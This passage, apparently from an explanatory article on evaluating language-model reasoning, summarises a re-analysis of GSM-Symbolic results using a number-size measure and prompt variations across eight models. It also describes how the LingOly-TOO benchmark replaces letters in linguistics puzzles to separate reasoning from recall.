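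Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder, which is a different problem from failing to understand the question. To measure this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in a problem:

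γ = Σ log₁₀(*n*)

A problem with the numbers 15, 8 and 3 has a γ of about 1.18 + 0.90 + 0.48 = 2.56. With 150, 80 and 30 it would be 5.56, because each added zero raises γ by 1. When the researchers took γ into account, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. γ is a crude measure because it ignores fractions and the kind of calculation.

They then varied the prompts for the eight models. Some prompts listed the given quantities before the solution, and others asked for a short Python program, so that the computer did the arithmetic. The results point to different weaknesses:

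- **Gemma-2b** no longer showed a significant drop when the prompt listed the quantities, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what.
- **Phi-2** no longer showed one when it wrote programs, which suggests a weakness in arithmetic.
- **Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B** showed a drop only with the original prompt and were largely unaffected by larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues could explain this only by patterns learned in training.
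- **Llama 3 8B** did much worse overall with the reworded prompts and often gave no answer. The gap between old and new problems was no longer significant, but that was hardly an improvement.

The researchers inferred these explanations from the models' answers alone and present them as hypotheses. Their re-analysis left out OpenAI's models, newer models, and two other parts of the original study, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues made problems harder or added irrelevant information. The re-analysis weakens the general claim that models can't reason, but it doesn't show that changing a problem's surface details has no effect on accuracy.

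### Removing recall while keeping the logic

LingOly-TOO, a benchmark from 2025, uses puzzles from linguistics competitions, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. A model may already know the language and not need the examples, so the benchmark replaces letters in the foreign words by fixed rules that preserve the patterns needed to solve the puzzle.

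Here is a simple illustration with Swahili:

| Meaning | Swahili | With letters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| book | kitabu | pidalu |
| books | vitabu | gidalu |
| knife | kisu | pimu |
| knives | ? | ? |

In the Swahili version, the solver notices that "ki" becomes "vi" in the plural and answers "visu". In the other version, "pi" becomes "gi" and the answer is "gimu". Both versions require the same reasoning, but a model that has learned the word "visu" can use that knowledge only in the Swahili version.

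This change adds no distractors to reject and no option to avoid, unlike none-of-the-others replacement, and it doesn't change the size of any numbers, unlike the new versions in GSM-Symbolic. A fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence that the model had relied on prior knowledge, although that may be knowledge of Swahili rather than memory of the puzzle.

The unfamiliar spelling could still cause some of the fall, because a model may split strange words into more tokens, which may make them harder to compare. A tester could estimate this effect by replacing the letters in puzzles based on a newly invented language. The model would have no prior knowledge of that language to lose, so any fall would have to come from the spelling.
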